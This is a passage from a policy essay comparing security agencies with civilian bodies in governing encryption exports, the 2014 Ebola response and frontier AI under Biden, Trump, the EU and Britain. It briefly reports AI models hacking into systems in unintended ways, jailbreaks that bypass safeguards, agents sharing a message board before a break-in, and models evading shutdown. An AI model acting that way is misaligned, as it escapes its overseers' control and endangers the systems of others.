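| 1998 | Commerce | 56-bit products after one review, with no promise about key recovery |
| January 2000 | Commerce | Retail products with keys of any length, after one review |

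The biggest change came more than three years after the 1996 transfer, which suggests that the transfer itself did not cause the retreat. Diffie and Landau attribute the change mainly to the internet, which created a huge demand for encryption, and to programmers around the world who shared source code that customs officers could not stop. Pressure also came from court rulings, won by a graduate student, Daniel Bernstein, that the controls violated free speech. European governments loosened their own rules, and the US military wanted to buy cheap commercial software with good security. In 1999 a bill to relax the controls passed all five House committees that handled it, and the administration gave way before the full House could vote.

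Clinton's officials had also failed to convince experts they might have expected to agree with them. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. Many of the 16 experts on its panel were former government officials, and 13 had security clearances, but knowledge of the classified evidence had not persuaded them that the controls should stay as they were.

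The transfer made little difference to secrecy, because Commerce adopted the claim that classified evidence justified the controls. But Diffie and Landau describe how officials shifted from talking mostly about foreign intelligence to talking about terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles as the Justice Department joined the process. Its involvement also moved government proposals towards what police needed, such as access under a court order, and away from the broad, invisible surveillance that intelligence agencies wanted. Those agencies lost some of their enthusiasm for the proposals, although the NSA remained involved in the process.

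By 2000, ordinary customers had much freer access to cryptography, but controls remained tight for foreign governments and for equipment that protects large communications networks, the NSA's most valuable targets. In *Stopping Science*, a critical history, Banisar argues that the NSA had led efforts to limit public cryptography since the Second World War, later with help from the Justice Department and the FBI. The 2000 rules fit that account because they dropped controls the NSA could no longer enforce and kept those it valued most.

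The return to ordinary rules is still incomplete. Commerce's *Encryption Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2010) still justified the controls by the need to stop opponents of the United States from hiding "hostile or criminal activities". Some reporting duties ended only in 2021. As of August 2026, almost 30 years after the move to Commerce, BIS's rule *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)* still required companies to send certain requests and reports to a coordinator at Fort Meade, Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters.

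### Ebola, 2014

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the Ebola epidemic in West Africa an international public health emergency on 8 August 2014, after aid groups had warned for months that it was out of control. *Ebola Outbreak Threatens World Security* (Akst) reported that more than 2,600 people had died by the time the UN Security Council met on 18 September. The Council said in a resolution that the epidemic's "unprecedented extent" made it a threat to international peace and security (United Nations, 2014). The resolution had 134 co-sponsors, more than any earlier one, according to Scrip's *Ebola*.

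Science's *U.N. Security Council passes historic resolution to confront Ebola* reports that members called for more health workers and supplies and urged countries not to isolate Liberia, Sierra Leone and Guinea. The Council had adopted a health agency's remedies rather than the sanctions or troops that a threat to peace would normally suggest.

WHO and the world's armies did not compete for control of the response to the 2014 Ebola outbreak. WHO could declare the emergency but had too few doctors, beds and aircraft to deal with it. On 2 September, Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity that usually keeps its distance from armies, asked governments to send civilian and military teams trained to handle biological hazards. Two weeks later, President Barack Obama announced a military mission to Liberia. The US Agency for International Development, a civilian body, led the American response,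 and the armed forces supported it.

Obama said he would send up to 3,000 troops, and about 2,800 were in the region at the peak. They planned 17 treatment units with 100 beds each and built 11. They also ran laboratories, trained health workers and moved supplies, but they did not treat Ebola patients in these units. The first unit opened in November, after new cases in Liberia had fallen sharply. *The New York Times* reported in April 2015 that the 11 units had treated 28 Ebola patients in total, and that nine of them had treated none.

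Critics took these figures as proof that the Americans had built the wrong thing too slowly. Liberians had changed how they buried their dead and cared for the sick, and some local officials thought more money should have gone to such community efforts. The Americans could reply that nobody knew in September that cases would fall. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had warned that, allowing for cases doctors missed, Liberia and Sierra Leone could have up to 1.4 million cases by January if nothing changed. One would also hope for reserve beds to stay empty. Defenders credit the mission's laboratories with faster test results and say its arrival reassured Liberians and encouraged other countries to send help.

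Both sides have a point. It was reasonable to order beds in September, but harder to justify finishing so many of them after cases had started to fall. Even if the army put up buildings quickly for a construction project, that pace was slow for an epidemic.

The American military's Ebola mission fits the four expectations poorly. It had little to keep secret and no enemy to fight. Almost all the troops were home by the end of April 2015, whereas WHO's emergency declaration lasted until March 2016. Comparing these dates somewhat favours the army, because its job was narrower and the virus was still circulating when it left.

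Decisions about quarantine are more revealing. In October 2014 the Pentagon ordered 21 days of quarantine for every soldier returning from the Ebola mission in West Africa, although few had been near a patient. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency, recommended only health monitoring for other travellers with the same low risk. The disease, countries and month were the same, which suggests a military habit, but the civilian governors of New York and New Jersey, who faced frightened voters, had ordered quarantines for returning health workers a few days earlier. The role of armies also varied between countries. In August 2014 Liberia's government used soldiers and police to seal off West Point, a crowded district of Monrovia. Security forces fired at protesters, a teenager died, and the government lifted the quarantine after ten days.

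### Does authority, expertise or mission explain more?

The four cases give uneven support to the expectations about a security agency's lead.

| Expectation | Atomic energy | Government computers | Encryption exports | Ebola |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More secrecy | No, civilians kept strict secrecy | Mixed | Little change after the transfer | No |
| More focus on adversaries | Little difference | Yes | Some, though Justice mattered more than Commerce | No |
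| More control of access | Little, except over custody of bombs | Yes | Little difference at first | Mixed |
| Slower return to ordinary rules | Slow under civilians | Partly, through the 1989 memorandum | Slow, with a security review still in place | No, the troops left first |

The type of danger could explain much of this pattern, since any official would hide the design of an atomic bomb and hardly any would hide the number of beds in a clinic. The timing also matters, because the first two contests took place at the start of the Cold War or during it, and the encryption controls loosened after it ended, when any agency in charge might have relaxed them. By the late 1990s, the software industry also had far more to lose from controls than in 1977.

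The reasons for the transfers also make their effects harder to isolate. Congress moved computer standards because it disliked what the NSA was doing, so the same legislators would probably have pushed the NSA towards openness if they had left it in charge. Clinton moved encryption partly to please industry, then wrote rules that kept the security agencies involved. The security agencies kept some influence in both cases, which makes the effect of a civilian lead look smaller than it might be after a complete transfer of control.

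A closer comparison comes from 1999, when five House committees considered the same threat and the same bill to loosen encryption controls. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Judiciary, Commerce and International Relations committees reported fairly liberal versions, while the Armed Services and Intelligence committees reported much more restrictive ones. Representatives who worry about security tend to seek seats on security committees, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, the split suggests that a body's usual work affects how it handles an unfamiliar problem.

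Formal authority explains the least about what happened in the first few years. The Atomic Energy Commission, NIST and Commerce each took charge by law or presidential order, but each continued much of what the security bodies had been doing. Formal authority mattered more later, because it determined who could object. Software companies could send comments to Commerce and lobby committees that oversaw trade, but nobody outside the government could do much about a classified directive.

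Inherited mission explains the atomic case best. The commission took over the Manhattan Project's factories, laboratories, staff and secrets during a growing rivalry with the Soviet Union, and Congress told it to keep making weapons, so the civilians in charge continued the bomb programme. Mission also helps explain the Ebola case, where American soldiers worked under a civilian plan to help patients and so had no reason to look for an enemy.

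Expertise explains more in the computer and encryption cases. NIST depended on the NSA's cryptographers even before Reagan's directive. When the government chose its first public encryption standard in the 1970s, IBM reportedly shortened the key to 56 bits after talks with the NSA, and critics suspected that the agency wanted a cipher it could break. Expertise also shaped the Ebola response, even though civilians led it. The armed forces were good at construction and transport, and they put up buildings in Liberia.

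The NSA had both the expertise and a mission to collect intelligence, so we can't distinguish their effects from its record alone. NIST's record is more informative. By 1997, universities and companies around the world employed many skilled cryptographers, and NIST held an open competition for a new encryption standard. In October 2000, it chose a design by two Belgians and invited public comments. NIST had the same legal authority over unclassified systems as when it issued Clipper, but it no longer had to rely so heavily on one intelligence agency for advice.

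## How have AI measures differed between security agencies and civilian bodies?

From 2023 to early 2025, US officials tested advanced AI mainly through NIST, the Commerce Department's standards body. In June 2026 Trump gave the director of the NSA the job of deciding which models are capable enough to need government review. Ten days later the Commerce Department used an export power to suspend foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. These arrangements and their European counterparts differ in who decides, what evidence officials use, how much they publish, what they can order and how a measure ends.

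### Testing under Biden

Executive Order 14110 on safe AI, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, left most of the work to civilian departments. In it, he called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations" of AI systems and told agencies to consider the views of industry, universities, civil society and labour unions where feasible. NIST wrote guidance on testing, and its new AI Safety Institute tested models.

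Biden also required companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the protection of the model's weights and the results of safety tests. He based this requirement on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a law for mobilizing industry for national defence. A civilian department was therefore already using a mild national-security power over AI in 2023. Commerce could collect information but could not stop a model's release.

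Because the threshold was public, a company could work out in advance whether it had to report. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the AI policy consultant De Mooy (2026) lists this as one advantage of measuring computing power, and the need for expensive hardware as another. But she calls such a threshold a screen, not a definition of risk. Developers can make a model much more capable after its main training with little extra computing, and better methods let them do more with the same amount.

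The testing was voluntary. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency and left out other leading developers. Even so, the American institute and its British counterpart published joint reports in late 2024 on their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

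In October 2024 Biden also assigned the NSA classified testing of whether AI models could help with cyberattacks, but he made the civilian institute the companies' main point of contact.

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He considered it a burden on industry, so the revocation does not show whether the danger had passed. The AI Safety Institute remained in place, and in June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

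### The NSA's role under Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, had unusually strong hacking abilities. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, traces the administration's change of approach to that announcement.

Officials spent several weeks arguing over how much to ask of AI companies. According to NOTUS, Trump's team pulled a similar plan in May after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns about its effect on the industry. Defense One (2026) reported that an earlier outline included a request for 90 days of access to new models before public release. Trump signed an order on 2 June that reduced the request to 30 days.

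The full text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a review in several steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, develop a classified way of measuring how well models can carry out cyber operations. They also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
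2. The NSA's director decides whether a particular model crosses it, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA's director and, where appropriate, other Pentagon officials.
3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

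NIST was the companies' main contact under Biden. It now advises on the design of the process, but Trump did not require the NSA's director to consult it about individual models.

Some reports, including JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, said the 30 days for government review come before a model's public release. The order's text places them before the model's release to trusted partners. If the government took the full 30 days and the company then gave its partners two weeks with the model, the public would get it 44 days after the government did.

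Under another clause in Trump's order, nothing in that section "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory system of licences, permits or clearance for new models. The section therefore gives officials no licensing power, but they keep whatever powers they have under other laws. Defense One read the clause more broadly, as forbidding agencies from imposing such requirements.

The administration presented the order as a continuation of its light approach to regulation. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the order alongside Trump's removal of Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies". According to JURIST, officials contrasted Biden's "top-down" methods with Trump's work "hand-in-hand with American industry".

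There are good reasons for giving the NSA this job. Its staff include some of the government's best hackers, who can judge whether a software flaw found by a model is trivial or would let someone into a power company's network. Keeping the tests secret could make it harder for a developer to train a model to score just below the threshold. The Congressional Research Service says early access gives agencies time to find dangerous abilities before the public can use them. A direct test of hacking ability should also be a better guide to hacking risk than the amount of computing used in training.

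Trump also gave work to civilian bodies. The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials could coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. CISA had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defensive tools, including access to covered models where appropriate.

The order is narrow, though. The NSA's director designates models by their cyber abilities alone, so a model that was good at evading shutdown but poor at hacking would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from AI safety, such as making systems act on human values, to protection against attacks. It also notes that major developers could decline to take part, and that federal systems holding sensitive details about AI models would attract attackers.

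### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, Anthropic announced that the government had ordered it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for anyone who was not a US national. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. It probably had no reliable way to check the nationality of all its users.

The government did not publish the order. Anthropic called it an "export controls directive" and said officials had cited "national security authorities". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018 as the likely legal basis, because news outlets reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick issued the directive. The act is Commerce's main authority over exports of goods and technology with both civilian and military uses.

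Under this act, Commerce can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often sent these "is informed" letters to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about particular customers. Export law also treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. A directive on exports could therefore apply to sharing technology with a French engineer in California.

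Just Security found the type of letter familiar but its breadth unprecedented. Commerce had not previously restricted exports of these models, and it now barred every foreign national from using them. A year earlier, the department had announced the end of Biden's AI export rule, saying the rule would have stifled innovation.

Only Anthropic gave a public account of the reasons. It said officials were worried about reported methods of "jailbreaking" the models, which means bypassing their safeguards against misuse. Anthropic described the weaknesses as minor and common to other companies' models. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but officials published no evidence to the contrary, so outsiders could not judge who was right.

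The Commerce Department did not explain why it had acted only against Anthropic. Some people suspected retaliation, since the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk in February. The Center for American Progress is deeply suspicious of the administration's motives but grants that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

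Commerce withdrew the directive on 30 June, after a shutdown that De Mooy counts as 19 days. Universities, health systems and banks had learned that the government could cut them off from an important supplier without warning. De Mooy objects that the government had published no criteria for a cutoff and no path to reinstatement.

### A civilian department with a security power

The directive makes it harder to compare security agencies with civilian bodies, because Commerce is a civilian department but acted much as a security agency would under the four expectations. Its officials kept the evidence secret, treated foreigners as the danger and controlled access by nationality.

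Commerce's case suggests that the choice of legal power can matter more than the choice of body. Commerce had behaved similarly after it took over encryption export controls in 1996. An analyst could instead count Commerce as a security agency whenever it runs export controls, but then no evidence could disprove the expectations, because anyone could reclassify a secretive civilian body in the same way.

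The power was also poorly suited to the danger. The directive left Americans free to use both models, but if criminals could bypass the models' safeguards, American criminals could do so as easily as foreign ones. Anthropic closed that gap, apparently as a side effect, when it disabled both models for everyone.

Commerce may have chosen export law because it had few other options. A car regulator can order a recall, but no federal law gives a regulator a similar power designed for AI models. Just Security warns that unless the government considers broader safety rules, Commerce may be left with only "one-off, private directives". With a recall power, Commerce could have told Anthropic what to fix, published a notice and lifted the restriction once the company had fixed it.

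The episode is also an unusual case of securitization because officials halted public access to two leading AI models without declaring an emergency or first persuading the public that anyone's survival was at stake. Bigo's account of security as daily work explains this better than the Copenhagen School's account of speeches and audiences, because the officials probably used a kind of letter that export officials send routinely. The measure was still exceptional because nobody had used such a letter so broadly before.

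### Is the voluntary review really a licence?

On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said the government had asked it to limit the release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. On 8 July, the news site Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

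The framework Trump ordered in June was due at the start of August. Officials reportedly finished it on time but declined to publish it. De Mooy reported on 5 August that roughly 100 organizations had been approved for early access to models, under criteria that were also unpublished.

The Center for American Progress argues that these steps amount to a licensing system in which the government sets the standards for powerful models, decides who may use them early and, in effect, decides when the public may use them. In its view, Commerce's treatment of Anthropic served as a threat to every other developer, which made the programme voluntary "in name only". It also says the directive starkly contradicted the June order's licensing clause. Legally it did not, because Commerce used a different power, but a developer that had read the clause as a promise would have had reason to feel misled.

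Strictly, a licence is permission that the law requires, and nobody has pointed to a law that OpenAI would have broken by releasing GPT-5.6 in June. OpenAI may have agreed to a gradual release out of fear, but it may also have thought it prudent or wanted the government's goodwill. The administration could add that OpenAI got its answer in 12 days, when 30 were allowed. Two cases from one summer are weak evidence of a permanent system, but they do show that, whatever the order called it, the country's leading developers expected to need the government's approval.

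De Mooy accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable in principle, since governments have reviewed technologies with military uses for decades. Her complaint is that officials have left themselves free to do as they like. She proposes judging the framework by whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress could answer these questions:

- What makes a model subject to review?
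- How long can a review last, and what happens when the time runs out?
- Who gets early access, and by what criteria?
- How can a developer challenge a decision?
- What will the public learn, and when?

Officials could answer all of these questions without revealing the tests. De Mooy points out that for decades, export rules stated publicly which encryption key lengths and computer speeds needed a licence, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. For AI, officials could publish the types of ability that trigger a review and keep the test problems secret. De Mooy also wants them to release yearly figures on how many models they reviewed, how long the reviews took and what they decided.

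Secrecy makes it hard to rule out abuse. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who gives one political party early access to a powerful model, or who delays a company because he has invested in its competitor. It has no evidence that either has happened. But if one did, the people harmed might never find out, because they have no published rule to check the decision against.

Even a published framework might miss some dangers. De Mooy argues that reviewing one model at a time overlooks what happens when many AI agents share tools and information. A score for a single model would not have revealed the message board that OpenAI's agents shared before the July break-in at Hugging Face.

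The framework was still secret in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) listed what outsiders did not know, such as which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two criticisms are not independent.

### "Super intelligence" and the Commerce centre

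On 29 September, Trump signed an order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), directing agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The White House summarized the order's purpose in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), a fact sheet. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until the end of November, to draft a legal definition. Some agencies were still using "AI" in early December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026).

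Calling AI "super" is praise, which is a poor way to begin arguing that AI threatens the nation. Trump qualified the praise on 4 December, saying that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed a two-page safety accord with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of checks. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, and a separate internal team should confirm that the monitoring works. An outside auditor should then assess the controls, and an independent committee of the company's board should receive everyone's reports and make sure managers fix any problems.

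The accord covers more dangers than the NSA's review does. Companies agreed to watch for alignment failures and for biological and chemical risks as well as cyber ones. They also agreed to keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways, after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all disclosed such incidents.

No public body enforces the accord. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, while Vice President JD Vance praised working with companies instead of regulating them. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump compared the accord to a constitution and said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety. It also cites a September poll in which 73% of Americans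 worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who signed the accord, and his wife had given $25 million to a political committee aligned with Trump.

Days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). An intelligence official now leads the president's main group on AI, although civilians with other responsibilities sit on it.

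The Commerce Department's testing centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Commerce had hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been running the centre as acting director. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

The centre has also stopped publishing its assessments of AI models. De Mooy writes that the administration reportedly ordered this days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Members of Congress asked for an explanation in August.

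The White House has been taking a larger part in the centre's work. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to the same report, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier.

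In November the Associated Press reported that officials at CAISSI had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. Critics cited in it fear that political appointees might soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more attention and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI but pointed to the Super Intelligence Force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers.

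If the reports are right, CAISSI has lost independence to the president's staff. This is a different problem from militarization, because neither Kratsios's office nor the White House as a whole is a security agency. A science adviser who wanted to protect the industry might suppress a worrying test result that an intelligence officer would take seriously.

### The EU and Britain

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has a civilian AI Office that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The strictest of these rules are presumed to apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. A developer whose model exceeds the EU threshold must notify the Commission but may argue that the model does not pose the risks the rules address. The Commission must publish a list of the models subject to the strictest rules while protecting trade secrets.

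The Commission can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model, order its withdrawal from the European market, or fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can challenge fines before the EU's Court of Justice and, after six months, ask the Commission to reconsider a designation. The written rules address most of De Mooy's questions, but the Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models only on 2 August 2026, so there is little practice to compare with the American cases.

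The EU's choice of a civilian body also reflects its treaties, which leave national security to the member states. The EU has no equivalent of the NSA that could have taken the job. Its openness may therefore come as much from the kind of organization it is as from any decision about how to treat AI.

Britain shifted its work on AI towards security but kept the same department in charge. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks, such as people using AI to carry out cyberattacks, develop chemical and biological weapons, or commit crimes such as fraud and child abuse, and would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office (the interior ministry) and planned closer work with defence scientists and the National Cyber Security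 Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ.

The institute nevertheless stayed within the civilian Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It keeps some details of its tests confidential, partly to prevent developers from gaming them, but has continued to publish research. It has no power to stop a release and depends on companies for access. The British case suggests that officials can describe AI as a security problem and borrow expertise from security agencies and still tell the public a good deal about what they find.

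### How do the four expectations fare?

| Arrangement | Who decides | Evidence | What is public | What officials can order | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order and the NIST agreements | Commerce and NIST | Company reports and voluntary tests | The threshold and some test results | Reports from companies | Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA's director | Classified cyber tests | The order, but not the framework | Nothing under the order itself | No end date |
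| Directive of 12 June | Commerce | Undisclosed | What Anthropic chose to reveal | An end to foreigners' access | Commerce withdrew it on 30 June |
| Accord of 29 September | The companies | Internal checks and outside audits | The accord | Nothing | Companies can leave |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Company documents and official tests | The threshold and a list of models | Fixes, withdrawals and fines | Developers can seek reassessment |
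| UK AI Security Institute | Companies decide on releases | Voluntary tests | Much of the research | Nothing | Companies can stop cooperating |

The NSA-led review is more secretive than Biden's testing programme or the European rules, which fits the expectation about secrecy. It is less clear that the NSA is the reason. The White House chose to withhold the framework, and Commerce's directive was more secretive than the NSA's review, of which Trump had published an outline. The Commerce centre offers the best comparison. It published test results in 2024 but had stopped by the summer of 2026. It belonged to the same civilian department throughout, but the president changed and so, reportedly, did the administration's instructions.

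The claim that security agencies focus more on adversaries has better support. Officials led by the NSA test models for hacking ability, whereas the European rules and even the companies' own accord also cover models that go wrong without an attack. But Mythos's hacking had just alarmed people, so a civilian body writing an order in June might have started with the same danger. The measure that distinguished most sharply between Americans and foreigners also came from a civilian body, the Commerce Department.

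Control of **access** appears to fit the expectation well. Under Executive Order 14409, the government gets access to a model first, followed by selected partners and then everyone else. A civilian regulator under the EU's rules would more often set conditions that apply to all customers. Commerce's directive again complicates the comparison, because it tried to let Americans keep two models that foreigners would lose.

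The evidence so far doesn't show a slower return to ordinary rules. Commerce lifted its directive within three weeks. Executive Order 14409 has no end date, but it is six months old, and Trump or a successor could revoke it as quickly as Trump revoked Biden's order. The AI Act was designed to be permanent, so its duration isn't evidence of a failure to return to normal.

With so few cases, it is hard to separate Trump's influence from the NSA's. He gave the agency its new role, and his administration was behind the Commerce directive, the accord and the changes at CAISSI, so NIST might have been just as secretive if he had left it in the lead. The models NIST tested in 2024 were also far less capable than Mythos, and Biden's officials might have become more secretive too if they had faced a model that could hack so well.

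The comparison may also be missing some cases. Commerce doesn't publish its "is informed" letters, and the public learned of the June directive only because Anthropic announced it. If another company had quietly complied with a similar order, no comparison would include it. Researchers are therefore least likely to see the measures most relevant to the expectation about secrecy.

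## Would declaring an emergency militarize AI governance?

A president could declare an emergency over AI without giving the military or intelligence agencies control of it. In 2023, Biden declared one over China's progress in AI and gave most of the work to the Treasury. Security agencies can also gain influence over AI without a declaration, as they did in 2026. A declaration could still make militarization more likely, depending on whom the president puts in charge, how rival governments react and how much AI companies need defence customers.

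### Signs of militarization

Armed forces use AI, as they use lorries and telephones, without necessarily governing it. In the autumn of 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two months later an internal Pentagon memo set deadlines for firming up the plan (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command would be a big step in the military use of AI, but it wouldn't by itself give the Pentagon a say in which models a company may sell to hospitals. Military control over civilian AI begins when defence or intelligence bodies make such decisions, or when companies make them to suit those bodies.

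| Question | Sign of militarization | Sign of civilian governance |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads? | Military or intelligence officials decide which models companies may release | A civilian regulator decides, perhaps with advice from security agencies |
| Who pays? | Most public money for AI comes from defence and intelligence budgets | Most of it comes from civilian budgets |
| What is secret? | The rules and the reasons for decisions | Only details such as test questions and intelligence sources |
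| What is the aim? | An advantage over rivals | Limits on dangerous AI, including the government's own |
| May companies refuse military uses? | A company that refuses faces penalties beyond the lost sales | The military buys from someone else |

These signs don't always appear together. After 1946, a civilian commission ran American atomic energy but spent much of its effort building bombs. Conversely, the army could lead an effort at restraint by enforcing a halt to AI development that covered its own projects.

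### How a declaration could lead there

The president could put the defense secretary or an intelligence chief in charge of the emergency. A declaration can also free up money. After Trump declared an emergency at the Mexican border in 2019, the Pentagon diverted $3.6 billion from military construction projects to a border wall. A president might try to pay for data centres on military bases in a similar way.

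AI governance can also become militarized more slowly, as companies come to depend on defence customers. A company that earns much of its income from the Pentagon has reason to build what the Pentagon wants and to keep quiet about military uses the company dislikes. An emergency would increase this pressure if the government restricted commercial sales of the most powerful models and became their main buyer.

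The dependence is mutual, however. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, two former officials, Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz, assess the government's position. Nguyen, once the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, points out that the security agencies rely on models and data centres that they don't own and couldn't replicate. A company can bargain harder while the agencies have no good substitute for its product.

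A declaration could also start or speed up a race with a rival country, even if the president meant it as a safety measure.

### A race between two governments

Suppose two rival governments, A and B, each choose between restraint and mobilization. Restraint means limiting its most advanced AI projects. A government that mobilizes declares an emergency, puts its laboratories under military guard, hides their work and buys all the chips it can. The numbers below are invented. Higher is better, and A's result comes first in each pair.

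| | B restrains | B mobilizes |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A mobilizes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by mobilizing and 3 by holding back. If B mobilizes and builds AI that could disable A's defences, A gets 1 by mobilizing and 0 by holding back. A therefore does better by mobilizing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both mobilize and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both held back.

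Suppose that leading alone is worth 2 instead of 4. A government that expects its rival to hold back does best by holding back too, since it gets 3 rather than 2. Mutual restraint is then stable, in the sense that neither side gains by abandoning it alone. But a race is also stable, because a government that expects its rival to mobilize still does better by mobilizing, which gets it 1 rather than 0.

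The outcome then depends on what each side believes about the other. If B thinks A will choose restraint with probability *p*, B can expect 3*p* from restraint and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, from mobilizing. Restraint is better for B only if *p* is greater than one half.

An emergency can push *p* below that level. Say B is 70% confident that A will hold back, so it expects 2.1 from restraint and 1.7 from mobilizing. A then declares an emergency because it fears that terrorists will steal its models. It guards its data centres, classifies its research and hires hackers to test its networks. A government preparing an attack would do the same things, so B's confidence falls to 40%. B now expects 1.2 from restraint and 1.4 from mobilizing, so it mobilizes. A takes this as proof that it was right to be afraid. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma.

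Restraint is stable on the assumption that leading alone is worth less than mutual restraint. Leaders might believe this if they thought nobody could control the most advanced systems, since winning the race would then not benefit them. They might also believe it if they expected to be caught. Suppose a government that secretly mobilizes gets 4 if it escapes notice, but only 1 if its rival finds out in time and mobilizes too. If the probability of detection is *d*, its expected payoff is 4(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 4 − 3*d*. This is less than the 3 it would get from mutual restraint whenever *d* is greater than one third.

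Real governments have more than two options and can change course, so these thresholds aren't estimates. But the example shows why the details of a declaration matter. Measures that a rival can inspect make restraint easier to sustain, while secret measures make it harder, even when they are meant for defense.

### Memorandum 11

On 5 June 2026, three days after giving the NSA its role in reviewing new models, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in defence and intelligence without declaring an emergency. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries".

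Trump told the security agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly and to buy from several suppliers. He gave officials 90 days to plan secure computing facilities and an AI test range, update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and issue a classified annex. He also banned unlawful surveillance and the use of AI to censor free speech, and held commanders responsible for following the rules.

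The agencies must also ensure that no company can switch off, degrade or secretly change an AI system that the armed forces depend on. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, although agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year. Trump did not make clear whether a written limit on military use violates those policies if the company has no technical way to enforce it.

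Most of this concerns military use of AI. Any army would want to know that a supplier couldn't disable its equipment during a battle. Other provisions reach further into civilian AI companies. Trump told defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with willing companies on protecting their technology, which could include help vetting staff. He also put the NSA, with the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence, in charge of standard test methods for national-security AI. Nguyen contrasts this with Biden's reliance on NIST.

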